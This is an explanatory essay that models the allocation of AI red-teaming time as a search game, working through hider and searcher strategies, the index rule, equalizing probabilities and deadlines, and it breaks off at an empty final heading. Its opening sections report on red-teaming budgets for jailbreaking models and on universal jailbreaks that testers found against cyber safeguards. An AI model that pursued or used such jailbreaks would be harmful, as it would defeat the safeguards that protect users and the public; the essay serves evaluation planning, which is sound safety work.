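# Search games as a model for allocating red-teaming time

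## Red-teaming on a budget and the game of hiding and searching

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model behave badly in order to find its flaws before others do. A flaw here is any behaviour the evaluator is looking for that some inputs trigger, such as giving usable help with a cyberattack or deleting a user's files without permission. Nobody has time to try every input, so an evaluator must choose where to spend the hours available. Mathematicians have studied a similar choice since the early 1960s in search games, where one player hides in one of several places and another looks through them. Each look takes time and may miss the hider even in the right place.

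Suppose an evaluator has 52 hours and three parts of a model's input space to test, the input space being everything that a user could send to the model. The parts might be short questions in English, conversations in a less common language, and long tasks in which the model works with tools. Each part is a location, and one test, or one fixed block of testing, is a look. Looks at the three locations take different amounts of time, and they differ in their chance of exposing a flaw that really is there:

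| Location | Search time (t) | Detection probability (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 hours | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 hours | 0.1 |

The numbers are invented. How should the evaluator divide the 52 hours?

One simple plan is to divide the hours equally among the locations, which allows 17 looks at location 1, 8 at location 2 and 4 at location 3. Another is to go round the three locations in turn, which allows 7 looks at each. Either plan uses 49 hours and leaves 3 over, and either would almost certainly expose a flaw in location 1. Four looks at location 3 would miss a flaw there with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, while seven would miss it with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At location 2, equal hours do better, missing a flaw 17% of the time compared with 21% for equal looks. Which plan is better therefore depends on where the flaw is, which the evaluator does not know.

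### The red-teaming budget

Developers of leading models spend far more than 52 hours on red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, describes more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. This work searched for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards over more than a month. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of the automated work on the next model, excluding the computation used by the attacking models.

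Budgets of this size have not been enough to find every jailbreak. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated methods found for GPT-5.6 let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, and OpenAI reduced that to 0% with further safeguards. Yet the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones. Some of its testers' speed probably came from being able to read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the safety policy, which ordinary attackers cannot do. Even so, total hours seem to be a poor guide to how well a search has gone.

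Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI still thought that some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model built on deep learning, and said it aimed to make them slow and laborious to discover. The research organisation FAR.AI scores this kind of difficulty. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

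No budget is large enough to test every prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so one harmless answer does not show that the prompt is safe. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that evaluation has become a problem of allocating limited effort, and they propose solving it with security games, a family of models related to search games.

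### The rules of the game

*A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook, 2021) describes the version of the search game closest to the evaluator's problem. The hider picks one of n locations and stays there. The searcher then looks in one location at a time, returning to locations as needed, until they find the hider. A look in location i takes tᵢ units of time and, if the hider is there, finds them with probability αᵢ (written qᵢ in many papers), whatever happened on earlier looks. There are no false alarms. Both players know all the search times and detection probabilities before they start. The payoff is the total search time, and the hider tries to maximize its average while the searcher tries to minimize it.

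The hider chooses one of n locations, while the searcher has to choose an endless sequence of them, such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on, because any finite number of looks might miss the hider. The problem is hard only because the searcher doesn't know where the hider is. A searcher who knew would look only there and find the hider in t/α hours on average, which is 2, 10 and 40 hours for the three locations in the example.

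Four ideas from game theory and probability carry the analysis.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader* (Norris, 1962) gives the example of a moonshiner with an illegal still in the hills of Tennessee and a federal agent who searches one area a day. The moonshiner makes another day's profit each day the agent fails to find the still, and the agent tries to keep that profit as low as possible.

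A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. With two identical boxes, for instance, the hider can toss a coin. Randomness matters because a predictable player is easy to exploit. If the hider always chose location 3, where finding a flaw is slowest, the searcher would stop searching the other two.

The value of the game is the average search time that each player can guarantee, whatever the other does. Suppose there are two boxes, each takes an hour to search, and the searcher never misses the object when looking in the right box. If the hider picks a box by tossing a coin, the search lasts 1.5 hours on average, whichever box the searcher opens first. If the searcher tosses a coin to decide which box to open first, the average is also 1.5 hours, wherever the object is hidden. The value is therefore 1.5 hours. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box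 Searching Games*, works out the same game when the searcher can look in the right box and miss the object. If that happens half the time, the value rises to 3.5 hours.

When a look finds nothing, the searcher uses Bayesian updating to revise the probability that the hider is in that location. If the probability was p before the look, it is p(1 − α)/(1 − pα) afterwards. Lidbetter gives an example with two boxes, each with probability 1/2 and α = 1/2. A failed look in the first box lowers its probability to 1/3 and raises the second's to 2/3. A failed look in the second box then returns both to 1/2.

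In the three-location example, the same rule shows that a failed look is stronger evidence at some locations than at others. Suppose the evaluator initially considers each location equally likely. One failed look at location 1, which takes an hour, cuts its probability from 33% to 20%. One failed look at location 3 takes four hours and cuts its probability only to 31%. A clean result from a weak test is therefore weak evidence of safety. The best search plan depends on both the strength of each test and the time it takes, which are combined in a quantity called the search index.

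### Where the game came from

*Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) traces the origins of search theory to air defence in England and the US Navy's hunt for German submarines during the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman set out the methods in 1946. One of his problems was how to divide a fixed amount of search effort among several cells to maximise the chance of detection, given the probability that the target is in each. The evaluator's problem is similar, but Koopman's searcher already knows the probabilities, and no opponent chooses them.

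Norris added the opponent in a September 1962 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The motive was arms control, in which inspectors visit places where a country might be building forbidden weapons and must assume that the country chose the place with their visits in mind. Norris let the evader watch the searcher and move between looks, usually at a penalty, and solved mainly the game with two boxes. Norris did not claim that the model, which left out politics and made many simplifications, was valid for the inspection problem that had suggested it, and the same caution applies to red-teaming.

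Bram (1963), in *A 2-Player N-Region Search Game*, a memorandum written for the US Navy four months later, allowed any number of regions but did not let the hider move. The payoff was the expected number of looks, so every look counted equally. Bram proved that the searcher has an optimal strategy that mixes at most as many search sequences as there are regions. Many accounts of search games begin with Rufus Isaacs, who in 1965 described a game in which the hider picks a point in a region and the searcher travels through it. Shmuel Gal extended that idea to networks in 1979, for both stationary and moving hiders. This work grew into a large field, but its searchers travel along paths, whereas an evaluator can switch topics at will, so the older game with boxes fits red-teaming better.

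The theory did not fully cover boxes with different search times until the 2020s. In a 2023 journal paper, Clarkson and colleagues proved that both players have optimal strategies for any number of locations and any search times, and gave an algorithm for approximating them. Researchers continue to vary the rules. In *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026), for example, the hider sees part of the searcher's route and may then switch once to a place the searcher has not yet visited.

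### Five premises

When the game is applied to red-teaming, the evaluator is the searcher, the flaw is the hider, each part of the input space is a location, and each test is a look. The solution of the game is then a way to allocate testing time. Whether that allocation is any good depends on five premises.

1. **The input space divides into separate locations.** A hider is in exactly one box, and a look into one box cannot find a hider in another. Topics, languages and types of task overlap, however, and a universal jailbreak works across many of them at once.

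2. **Each look has a known time and a fixed detection probability.** The evaluator needs t and α for every location before testing starts, and the tenth look must have the same chance of success as the first. Human red-teamers learn as they go. OpenAI prefers outside testers who have worked on several of its launches for exactly this reason.

3. **Something chooses the flaw's place against the evaluator.** The moonshiner picks an area with the agent in mind. A flaw left over from training may be where it is for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's testing plan, and in that case a strategy designed to withstand a clever opponent could be needlessly cautious.

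4. **There is one flaw, and finding it ends the search.** UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds instead: the testers reported jailbreaks, the developer repaired the system, and the testers went back and found more.

5. **The evaluator cares about time to detection, or about detection by a deadline.** The first is the payoff in the classical game. The second belongs to a version that the mathematician Subelman studied in 1981, in which the searcher tries to maximise the chance of finding the hider before an announced time. A launch date is a deadline of this kind, while testing that continues after launch may have none.

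## How the game is solved when time is unlimited

With no deadline, the search continues until the searcher finds the target, and the average time this takes is what matters. The searcher's problem is fairly easy if the hiding probabilities are known, so it makes sense to solve that case first and then let the hider choose the probabilities.

### Searching with known hiding probabilities

Let p be the probability that the target is in a certain location, and let m be the number of looks there that have already failed. The target is there, escapes those m looks and turns up on the next one with probability p(1 − α)^m·α. Dividing by the time of the look gives the search index:

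p(1 − α)^m · α / t

The best plan is always to look next where the index is largest. The searcher can also use updated probabilities, because Bayesian updating doesn't change the ranking. It divides every location's index by the same number, the chance that the whole search has failed so far.

Suppose the three locations in the running example are equally likely. The indices start at 0.167 for location 1, 0.033 for location 2 and 0.008 for location 3. After three looks at location 1, its index has fallen to 0.021, so the searcher turns to location 2. After five looks at location 1 and seven at location 2, which take 19 hours in total, location 3 has the highest index for the first time.

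Why is this order the best? Lidbetter explains it with a picture that comes from Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*. Draw a graph with the hours spent along the bottom and the probability of having found the target up the side. Each look moves the graph t hours to the right and raises it by the chance of success on that look. The searcher spends those t hours only if all earlier looks have failed, so the average search time is

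Σ (time of the look) × (chance that the target is still hidden before it).

Each term in this sum is the area of a rectangle. Its width is the duration of the look, and it extends from the current height of the graph up to 1. A sloping line from the bottom left corner to the right side rises by the look's chance of success and divides the rectangle into a triangle below and a trapezium above.

Any plan with a finite average search time must look at every location infinitely often, since otherwise the search might never end. All such plans therefore contain the same triangles and differ only in their order. Because the total area of the triangles is fixed, the searcher can reduce only the area of the trapezia, which fill the space above the line of diagonals. That space is smallest when the triangles are ordered from steepest to shallowest, so that the line climbs as quickly as possible. A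 triangle's slope, its height divided by its base, is the search index.

Putting the steepest triangles first always gives a plan that can be carried out. Not every order does, because the second look at a location has to come before the third. Each failed look multiplies the location's index by 1 − α, which is less than 1, so its later triangles are flatter than its earlier ones and the steepest-first order keeps its looks in sequence.

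Swapping two looks shows the same trade-off. Suppose look A takes one hour and has a 10% chance of success, while look B takes four hours and has a 20% chance. Putting A first delays B's possible success by one hour, for an average delay of 0.2 hours. Putting B first delays A's possible success by four hours, for an average delay of 0.4 hours. A should therefore go first, even though B is twice as likely to succeed.

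The mathematician David Blackwell found the rule before Black did. Its other name, the Gittins index, comes from work on multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play next. Clarkson and colleagues recount that a commenter on a 1979 paper by Gittins pointed out that searching with known hiding probabilities is such a problem.

### The equalizing hiding strategy

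Equal hiding probabilities would be a poor choice for the hider in the running example. A target in location 3 would be safe for 19 hours, so the hider should use location 3 more often. As its probability rises, the searcher gets to it sooner. A natural place to stop is where the searcher has no reason to prefer any location for the first look, which means that pα/t is the same everywhere. The hiding probabilities must then be proportional to t/α:

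pᵢ = (tᵢ/αᵢ) / Σ(tⱼ/αⱼ)

Under the equalizing hiding strategy, the hider chooses each location with probability proportional to t/α, which is how long a searcher who knew where to look would take to succeed there. In the running example t/α is 2, 10 and 40 hours, which add up to 52, so the probabilities are 2/52, 10/52 and 40/52, or about 4%, 19% and 77%. All three indices start at 1/52.

The strategy makes the indices equal only at the start. After one failed look they differ again, and a hider who has to stay put cannot correct this. Norris showed that equalizing is optimal for a hider who may move after every failed look, and that the search then lasts Σt/α on average, which is 52 hours here. A hider who cannot move can do no better, so 52 hours is an upper limit on the value of the ordinary game. A lower limit is 40 hours, because a hider in location 3 would take that long to find on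 average even if the searcher knew the location. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023) uses both limits as a first step towards computing the value.

Two properties of optimal play help to pin it down further.

An optimal hider uses every location with positive probability. If the hider never used location 3, a searcher playing a best response would never search there. An optimal searcher plays only best responses to an optimal hider, so a target placed in location 3 would never be found, and the searcher's plan would not be optimal. An optimal searcher therefore never leaves out an unpromising location altogether, however slow it is to search.

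An optimal searcher takes the same average time to find the target wherever it is hidden. The searcher can keep the average at or below the value of the game, V, for every location. Against an optimal hider, the average over all locations is exactly V, so no location can take less than V, because another would then have to take more.

Clarkson and colleagues turned these properties into a test for optimality. A pair of strategies is optimal if and only if the searcher uses only index orders against the hider's probabilities and the average search time is the same at every location.

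They also showed that the searcher can always play optimally by choosing at random among at most n index orders. Two index orders against the same hiding probabilities can differ only where indices tie, and each order in the mix breaks all its ties using a single ranking of the locations. With three locations there are six possible rankings, so checking whether a given hiding strategy is optimal means solving a small finite game, but with eight locations there are 40,320.

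### Equal detection probabilities

The game has a simple solution when α is the same everywhere and every look takes one hour. By symmetry, the hider's equalizing strategy is to choose each of the n locations with probability 1/n. The searcher looks once at every location in some order. If that fails, each location's probability returns to 1/n and the search begins again.

Call one pass through all the locations a round. The target escapes each round with probability 1 − α, so the search fails in 1/α − 1 rounds on average before the successful one. Each failed round takes n hours, and the successful round takes (n + 1)/2 hours on average. The value is therefore

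V = n(1/α − 1) + (n + 1)/2 = n/α − (n − 1)/2.

For two locations and α = 1/2 this gives 4 − 1/2, which is the 3.5 hours in the earlier example with two boxes.

Search times may differ without spoiling the argument, because a complete round still multiplies every location's probability by the same factor. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, proved that the equalizing strategy remains optimal and that, with T for the time of one round,

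V = T/α − (1/T) Σ tᵢtⱼ,

where the sum takes each pair of locations once. With looks of 1, 2 and 4 hours and a detection probability of 0.2 everywhere, T is 7 and the value is 35 − 2 = 33 hours. The hider uses the three locations with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The searcher picks a starting location with those same probabilities, goes round the others in a fixed cycle, and repeats that order until the target turns up.

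Exact solutions are rare beyond this case. Even when looks never miss, a second target makes the game much harder to solve. Kleiner (2026) had to work with 72 different search trees in *An Exact Solution of the Two-Ball Multi-Look Search Game with Three Boxes*.

### A case where equalizing fails

Lidbetter gives an example with two locations where the equalizing strategy is not optimal. Each look takes an hour. The detection probability is 1/2 at location 1 and 15/16 at location 2, so four failed looks at location 1 are as informative as one failed look at location 2. After four failed looks at location 1 and one at location 2, the probability that the target is at each location returns to its starting value.

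The equalizing strategy uses location 1 with probability 15/23 and location 2 with probability 8/23. Since the indices are equal at the start, the searcher can begin with either location, and the rule then determines the remaining looks in a block of five. The two possible blocks are 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The table gives the average search time for three orders, the last of which is used below.

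| Search order | Target in location 1 | Target in location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 38/15 ≈ 2.53 hours | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 hours |
| B: repeat 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 46/15 ≈ 3.07 hours | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 hours |
| C: look once at 1, then follow A | 34/15 ≈ 2.27 hours | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 hours |

These times come from short equations. Under order A, for example, the look at location 2 ends after two hours. If the target is there, the searcher misses it with probability 1/16, and the search starts again after three more hours. The average time x to find it therefore satisfies x = 2 + (3 + x)/16, so x = 7/3 hours.

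Orders A and B both take longer when the target is in location 1, and so does any mixture of them, whether the searcher picks one at the start or switches between blocks. An optimal search would have to take equally long wherever the target is, so the equalizing strategy cannot be optimal here. It gives the hider 170/69 hours, or about 2.46, and the hider can do better by hiding the target in location 1 more often.

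The right probabilities are 15/19 for location 1 and 4/19 for location 2. Location 1 now starts with twice the index of location 2, so the searcher has to look there first. One failed look halves its index, making the two equal, and the searcher can then follow either A or B. Looking once at location 1 and then following B gives the same sequence as A, while following A after that look gives C. An optimal searcher therefore mixes A and C.

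Lidbetter stops at the equation for the mixture, which is easy to finish. If the searcher uses A with probability β, the two average times are equal when

(38/15)β + (34/15)(1 − β) = (7/3)β + (10/3)(1 − β).

Multiplying by 15 gives 34 + 4β = 50 − 15β, so β = 16/19. The searcher uses A with probability 16/19 and C with probability 3/19, and finds the target in an average of 142/57 (about 2.49) hours, wherever it is hidden. The calculation for the hider gives the same average: (15/19)(38/15) + (4/19)(7/3) = 142/57. Equalizing gives about 1.1% less.

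Roberts and Gittins (1978), in *The search for an intelligent evader*, had already looked for the point where equalizing stops being optimal in the game with two regions and equal search times. They considered pairs of detection probabilities for which s failed looks in one region are as informative as s + 1 in the other. Equalizing is optimal for such a pair exactly when s is at most 12. The game does not seem to change suddenly between s = 12 and s = 13, which suggests that exact optimality may be too strict a requirement.

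### How good equalizing usually is

Clarkson and colleagues measured how much the hider loses by equalizing. They generated thousands of games with two, three, five or eight locations, randomly drawing each search time between 1 and 5 and each detection probability from one of four ranges. In half the games, some combination of failed looks returns the probabilities to their starting values, as in Lidbetter's example. The other half, which they call acyclic, have no such combination. The table gives the percentage of acyclic games in which equalizing was exactly optimal.

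| Range of detection probabilities | 2 locations | 3 locations | 5 locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 ("varied") | 43.0% | 21.4% | 7.06% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 29.6% | 12.7% | 4.28% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 64.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 87.0% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

The losses behind the discouraging figures in the first two rows were small. For every number of locations, equalizing came within 1.78% of the optimum in 95% of the varied acyclic games. When all the detection probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.5, as they are in the running example, equalizing was rarely optimal but came within about 0.3% in 95% of games. Clarkson and Lin got almost identical figures when they repeated the acyclic experiments with a new algorithm.

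The losses follow a pattern because equalizing accounts for α/t, the chance of success per hour on the first look, but not for how much the searcher learns from a failure. Clarkson and Lin measure this by −ln(1 − α)/t, which they call the future benefit of a location. In Lidbetter's example it is 0.69 at location 1 and 2.77 at location 2. One failed look at location 2 almost rules it out, so the searcher can then concentrate on location 1. A hider who cannot move should therefore choose location 2 less often than under equalizing, as the optimal strategy does.

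Clarkson and Lin checked this explanation on 5,000 random games with two locations. Equalizing was not optimal in 3,049 of them, and in 3,001 of those, the optimal hider used the location with the smaller future benefit more often than equalizing would. This strongly supports the explanation, although it failed in the other 48.

For games without a simple solution, an algorithm narrows the gap between an upper and a lower limit on the value. It starts with a few index orders and solves the finite game in which the searcher must choose among them. The solution gives hiding probabilities and an upper limit on the value, since the searcher has fewer choices than in the full game. The best index order against those probabilities gives a lower limit. The algorithm adds that order to the searcher's list and repeats the process until the limits almost meet. For three locations with varied detection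 probabilities, the limits came within one part in a million of each other after about 16 rounds on average.

### Where the hours go

In the running example, following the rule of looking where the index is highest means spending most of the time where flaws are hardest to find. The chance of success per hour, given that the target is there, is 0.5 at location 1, 0.1 at location 2 and 0.025 at location 3. The optimal division of hours is almost the reverse of a division in proportion to these chances, which would give 80% to location 1, 16% to location 2 and 4% to location 3.

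This is because the index falls after each failed look, and it falls fastest where looks are most effective. One failed look at location 1 halves its index, while one at location 3 reduces it by only a tenth. The searcher therefore soon has little to gain from looking again at a location that is quick to test, and keeps going back to the slow one.

Black's paper contains a way to work out the long-run shares. Each possible look is a point on a line, placed at the logarithm of its index. The points for a given location are evenly spaced, because each failed look there lowers the logarithm by the same amount, −ln(1 − α). The searcher makes the looks in order, starting from the highest point. Over a long stretch of the line, the number of looks at a location is proportional to 1/(−ln(1 − α)), and the time spent there is proportional to t/(−ln(1 − α)).

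| Location | α/t | −ln(1 − α) | t/(−ln(1 − α)) | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.44 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.223 | 8.96 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.105 | 37.96 | 78.5% |

The hiding probabilities affect the early part of the search, but they do not appear in this formula. Changing p shifts all of a location's points along the line by the same amount, so their spacing stays the same. Even the searcher who thinks the three locations equally likely, and spends the first 19 hours on locations 1 and 2, will therefore spend nearly four fifths of the time on location 3 if the search goes on long enough.

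Against the equalizing hider, the division of the searcher's time settles quickly. The searcher looks once at each location, in any order, and then follows the indices. The next looks are at locations 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2 and then 1. After 52 hours, the searcher has made 2 looks at location 1 (2 hours), 5 at location 2 (10 hours) and 10 at location 3 (40 hours). The equal-hours plan allowed 17, 8 and 4 looks, respectively.

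Each location's share of these hours is close to its equalizing hiding probability (2/52, 10/52 or 40/52) because −ln(1 − α) is close to α when α is small. The approximation is worst at location 1, where α is 0.5.

Equalizing is also slightly suboptimal there. However the searcher breaks the opening tie, a target in location 1 lasts at most 39.4 hours on average, but the value of the game is at least 40 hours, so the search times cannot all equal the value. Equalizing guarantees the hider an average of 50.1 hours, while hiding with probabilities of 3%, 18.5% and 78.5% guarantees 50.2. The difference is tiny, so the equalizing probabilities of 2/52, 10/52 and 40/52 are good enough for planning.

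### Random and fixed search orders

In the earlier game with two boxes, the searcher tossed a coin so that the hider could not exploit a fixed search order. The hider may know that the searcher tosses a coin, but not how it will land.

When looks often miss, the searcher can also equalise the average search times for both locations by favouring location 1 early on and making up for it later. Suppose two locations each take an hour to search and α is 1/2. The searcher looks at 1, then at 2, and after that repeats 2, 1 forever. Location 1 is searched first in the opening round and location 2 is searched first in every later round, so the average search time is 3.5 hours for both. This is the value of the game, and the searcher achieves it without randomising.

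Bui and colleagues worked out when this compensation is possible. They studied games in which the probabilities return to their starting values after a certain number of failed looks at each location. These looks make up one cycle. Let r be the chance that the target escapes a whole cycle. The order used in the first cycle counts for 1 − r of the result, the order in the second for (1 − r)r, the third for (1 − r)r², and so on. A fixed sequence matches a random mixture if the searcher can divide these weights among the orders in the right proportions.

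In one example, a look takes 2 hours at location 1, 2.88 hours at location 2 and 5.12 hours at location 3, and the detection probability is 0.2 at all three. The random solution starts its cycle at these locations with probabilities 0.2, 0.288 and 0.512, respectively. Here r is 0.8, so the first three cycles have weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128. If the searcher starts the first cycle at location 1, the next two at location 2 and all the rest at location 3, the weights for each location add up to the probability that the random solution starts there.

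The searcher has to randomize if the first cycle gets more weight than the optimal mixture gives any one order, because later cycles cannot reduce that weight. In Lidbetter's two-location example, the searcher has to look at location 1 first and can then start a cycle with either location. The chance of escaping a cycle is only 1/16, so whichever order comes first gets a weight of at least 15/16, or about 94%. The optimal mixture gives neither order more than 16/19, or about 84%. Randomizing saves little time in this example. A searcher who always used order A would need 2.53 hours on average in the worst case, compared with 2.49 for the optimal mixture.

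When every location has the same detection probability, a fixed sequence can be optimal if that probability is at most 1/n, whatever the search times. If the search times are also equal, the exact limit is 1/2, above which the searcher has to randomize. With two locations whose probabilities return to their starting values, a fixed sequence is enough whenever r is at least 1/2, even if equalizing is not optimal for the hider. These are mostly cases where each look has a low chance of detection and the search is likely to be long.

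A fixed search order can sometimes be optimal even when looks are strong. Clarkson and colleagues give an example with two locations. A look takes 1 hour at location 1 and 0.6 hours at location 2, and the probability of detecting a target that is there is 0.4 at location 1 and 0.64 at location 2. Repeating the order 1, 2, 1 finds the target in 3.0625 hours on average, whichever location it is in. The searcher therefore doesn't need to randomize, and the hider plays optimally by choosing location 1 with any probability from 8/11 to 40/49. This happens only when the look times and detection probabilities satisfy an exact relationship.

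Bui and colleagues prefer fixed sequences because it is hard to justify a decision by saying that it came from the roll of a die, especially if it turns out badly. An evaluator may well feel the same. In the running example, the evaluator could apply the index rule as if the flaw were hidden in locations 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 3%, 18.5% and 78.5%. The order begins 3, 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, so the evaluator doesn't search location 1, the quickest, until 14 hours have passed. The average search time is then at most about 50.5 hours wherever the flaw is. Since the hider can guarantee an average of at least 50.2 hours against any plan, randomizing could save the evaluator at most about 20 minutes on average.

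## Searching against a deadline

A launch date or a contract fixes the hours of most red teams, so they need to know how likely a search is to succeed before time runs out. An evaluator with 52 hours cannot work this out from an average search time of about 50 hours. The payoff of the game therefore becomes the probability of finding the target by the deadline, whether in the first hour or the last. The searcher tries to maximize this probability, and the hider tries to minimize it.

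### One look at each location

Suppose that looks never miss and all take the same time, and that the searcher has time for k looks at n locations. If the searcher picks k locations at random, with every set of k equally likely, the chance of finding the target is k/n wherever it is. A hider who uses each location with probability 1/n limits the searcher to the same chance, since k looks cover at most k of the n locations. The value of the game is therefore k/n. With 20 topics and time to test five, the evaluator can guarantee a 25% chance of finding the target. An evaluator who always tests the same five topics can't guarantee any chance of finding it, because the hider can use one of the other 15.

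Dürr and Verschae pursue the same aim in binary search, where each query narrows down the target's location. They study cases with too few queries to guarantee finding the target, and construct a randomized strategy that maximizes the chance of finding it when it is in the worst position for the searcher.

When a look can miss, the hardest location to search matters more. Clarkson (2020), in *Optimal Search in Discrete Locations*, describes a model by Gal and Casas in which a predator can look in each place at most once before it tires, and catches prey it finds there only with probability α. If the number of looks, k, is small, the prey hides in each place with probability proportional to 1/α, and the predator succeeds with probability k/Σ(1/α). With detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, one look guarantees a success probability of 1/17, or about 6%. For two looks the formula gives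 12%, but prey that always hides in the third place escapes at least 90% of the time, so the true value is 10%, and a third look doesn't raise it. Similarly, an evaluator who tests each area at most once can't guarantee a success probability higher than the detection probability of the weakest test, and has to test some areas again to do better.

### Repeated looks of equal length

Subelman's 1981 game lets the searcher return to a location. Every look takes one unit of time, and both players know the deadline. Hohzaki points out that a plan in this game is a number of looks for each location, because the order no longer matters.

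Suppose two locations have detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and each look takes an hour. With one hour, the searcher's best strategy is to look at location 1 with probability 2/7 and location 2 with probability 5/7, which gives a 1/7 chance of success whichever location hides the target. With two hours, the searcher should look once at each location with probability 6/11 and twice at location 2 with probability 5/11. The chance of success rises to 3/11, or about 27%, for both locations: (6/11) × 0.5 at location 1, and (6/11) × 0.2 + (5/11) × 0.36 at location 2.

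Lin and Singham (2016), in *Finding a hider by an unknown deadline*, proved that a searcher who doesn't know the deadline can use a single randomized strategy that maximizes the probability of success for every deadline, even if the hider knows the deadline and uses that knowledge. In the first two hours of the example, the searcher starts at location 1 with probability 2/7 and then goes to location 2. A searcher who starts at location 2 moves to location 1 with probability 4/11 and otherwise searches location 2 again. Whether this search stops after one hour or two, it is the best mixture for that deadline.

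The hider's best strategy, unlike the searcher's, generally depends on the deadline. In the example, the hider should use location 1 with probability 2/7 (about 29%) against a one-hour deadline and 8/33 (about 24%) against a two-hour deadline. According to Clarkson, a hiding strategy that is best for every deadline exists only if all the locations are identical. In that case, the hider uses each of the n locations with probability 1/n, and Lin and Singham's search strategy also gives the lowest average search time.

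These results assume that every look takes the same time, as both Subelman's game and the 2016 paper require. An earlier technical report, *Robust search policies against an intelligent evader* (Lin and Singham, 2015), lets the time per look vary by location and shows how to compute a randomized policy that minimizes the expected search time. But the report's finding that the deadline policy is the more robust of its two policies applies only when looks take the same time at every location, so it doesn't cover the running example, where looks take 1, 2 and 4 hours.

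Looks of different lengths complicate the search even when the searcher knows the hiding probabilities. If all looks take the same time, the index rule from the game without a deadline also maximizes the chance of success by every deadline. If they don't, Clarkson explains, the rule is guaranteed to be best only when the deadline falls at the end of one of its looks. In the running example, the fixed order worked out earlier begins with a four-hour look at location 3. An evaluator who follows it and has to stop after three hours will have completed no looks, but could have completed three at location 1.

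In the game itself, there can be two deadlines for which no single strategy is best. With 4 hours in the running example, the best mixture looks at location 3 with probability 74.8% and guarantees a 7.5% chance of success. With 5 hours, the best mixture needs to complete a look at location 3 with probability 78.3% and guarantees a 7.8% chance. To reach 78.3%, the searcher must sometimes be partway through a look at location 3 when the fourth hour ends, and that look is wasted if the deadline turns out to be 4 hours.

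### Dividing the hours freely

Most of this difficulty comes from treating looks as indivisible. Red-teaming time is often easier to divide, since a tester can spend ten minutes more or less on a topic. Suppose that each short stretch of time at a location has the same chance of finding a target there, whatever has happened before, and let λ be that chance per hour. Cut x hours into m short looks, each with detection probability λx/m. They all miss with probability (1 − λx/m)^m, which approaches exp(−λx) as the looks become shorter. After x hours, the search has found a target in that location with probability

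1 − exp(−λx).

To maximize the guarantee over all locations, the searcher should make λx equal everywhere. If one location had a lower λx than the rest, the hider would use it, and the searcher could improve the guarantee by moving some time there. Let c be the common value of λx. Each location then gets c/λ hours. These must add up to the total time T, so c = T/Σ(1/λ). The time at each location is proportional to 1/λ, and the guarantee is

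D = 1 − exp(−T/Σ(1/λ)).

The hider can stop the searcher from doing better by choosing location i with probability pᵢ = (1/λᵢ)/Σ(1/λ). Then a search that spends xᵢ hours at each location i fails with probability Σ pᵢ exp(−λᵢxᵢ). An average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average, so this probability is at least exp(−Σ pᵢλᵢxᵢ). Since pᵢλᵢ is 1/Σ(1/λ) for every location, this bound equals exp(−T/Σ(1/λ)) however the searcher divides the T hours. Each player can therefore guarantee D, so D is the value of the game. Iida, Hohzaki and Sato (1994) obtain the same division in *Hide-and-Search Game with the Risk Criterion* as a special case of a game with costs and rewards.

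In the running example, the detection rates λ = α/t are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.025 per hour. Σ(1/λ) is again 52 hours, so a searcher with 52 hours spends 2, 10 and 40 hours at the three locations and guarantees a detection probability of 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The table compares this with whole looks and with an equal division of time.

| Location | Hours | Chance with divisible time | Whole looks | Chance with whole looks | Chance with 17.3 hours each (divisible time) |
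|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 63% | 2 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 63% | 5 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 40 | 63% | 10 | 65% | 35% |

An evaluator who believes that flaws are more common in easy locations might accept the equal split's 35% at location 3, but 35% is a poor guarantee.

Whole looks do slightly better than the formula because α/t only approximates the detection rate. The rate −ln(1 − α)/t reproduces whole looks exactly, and putting it in the formula gives 65.9%. This is an upper limit for any plan made of whole looks, random or not, because an unfinished look finds nothing. The plain schedule of 2, 5 and 10 looks guarantees 65.1%. In this example, an evaluator who ignored all the complications in the previous subsection would lose less than one percentage point.

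### Why randomizing does not help

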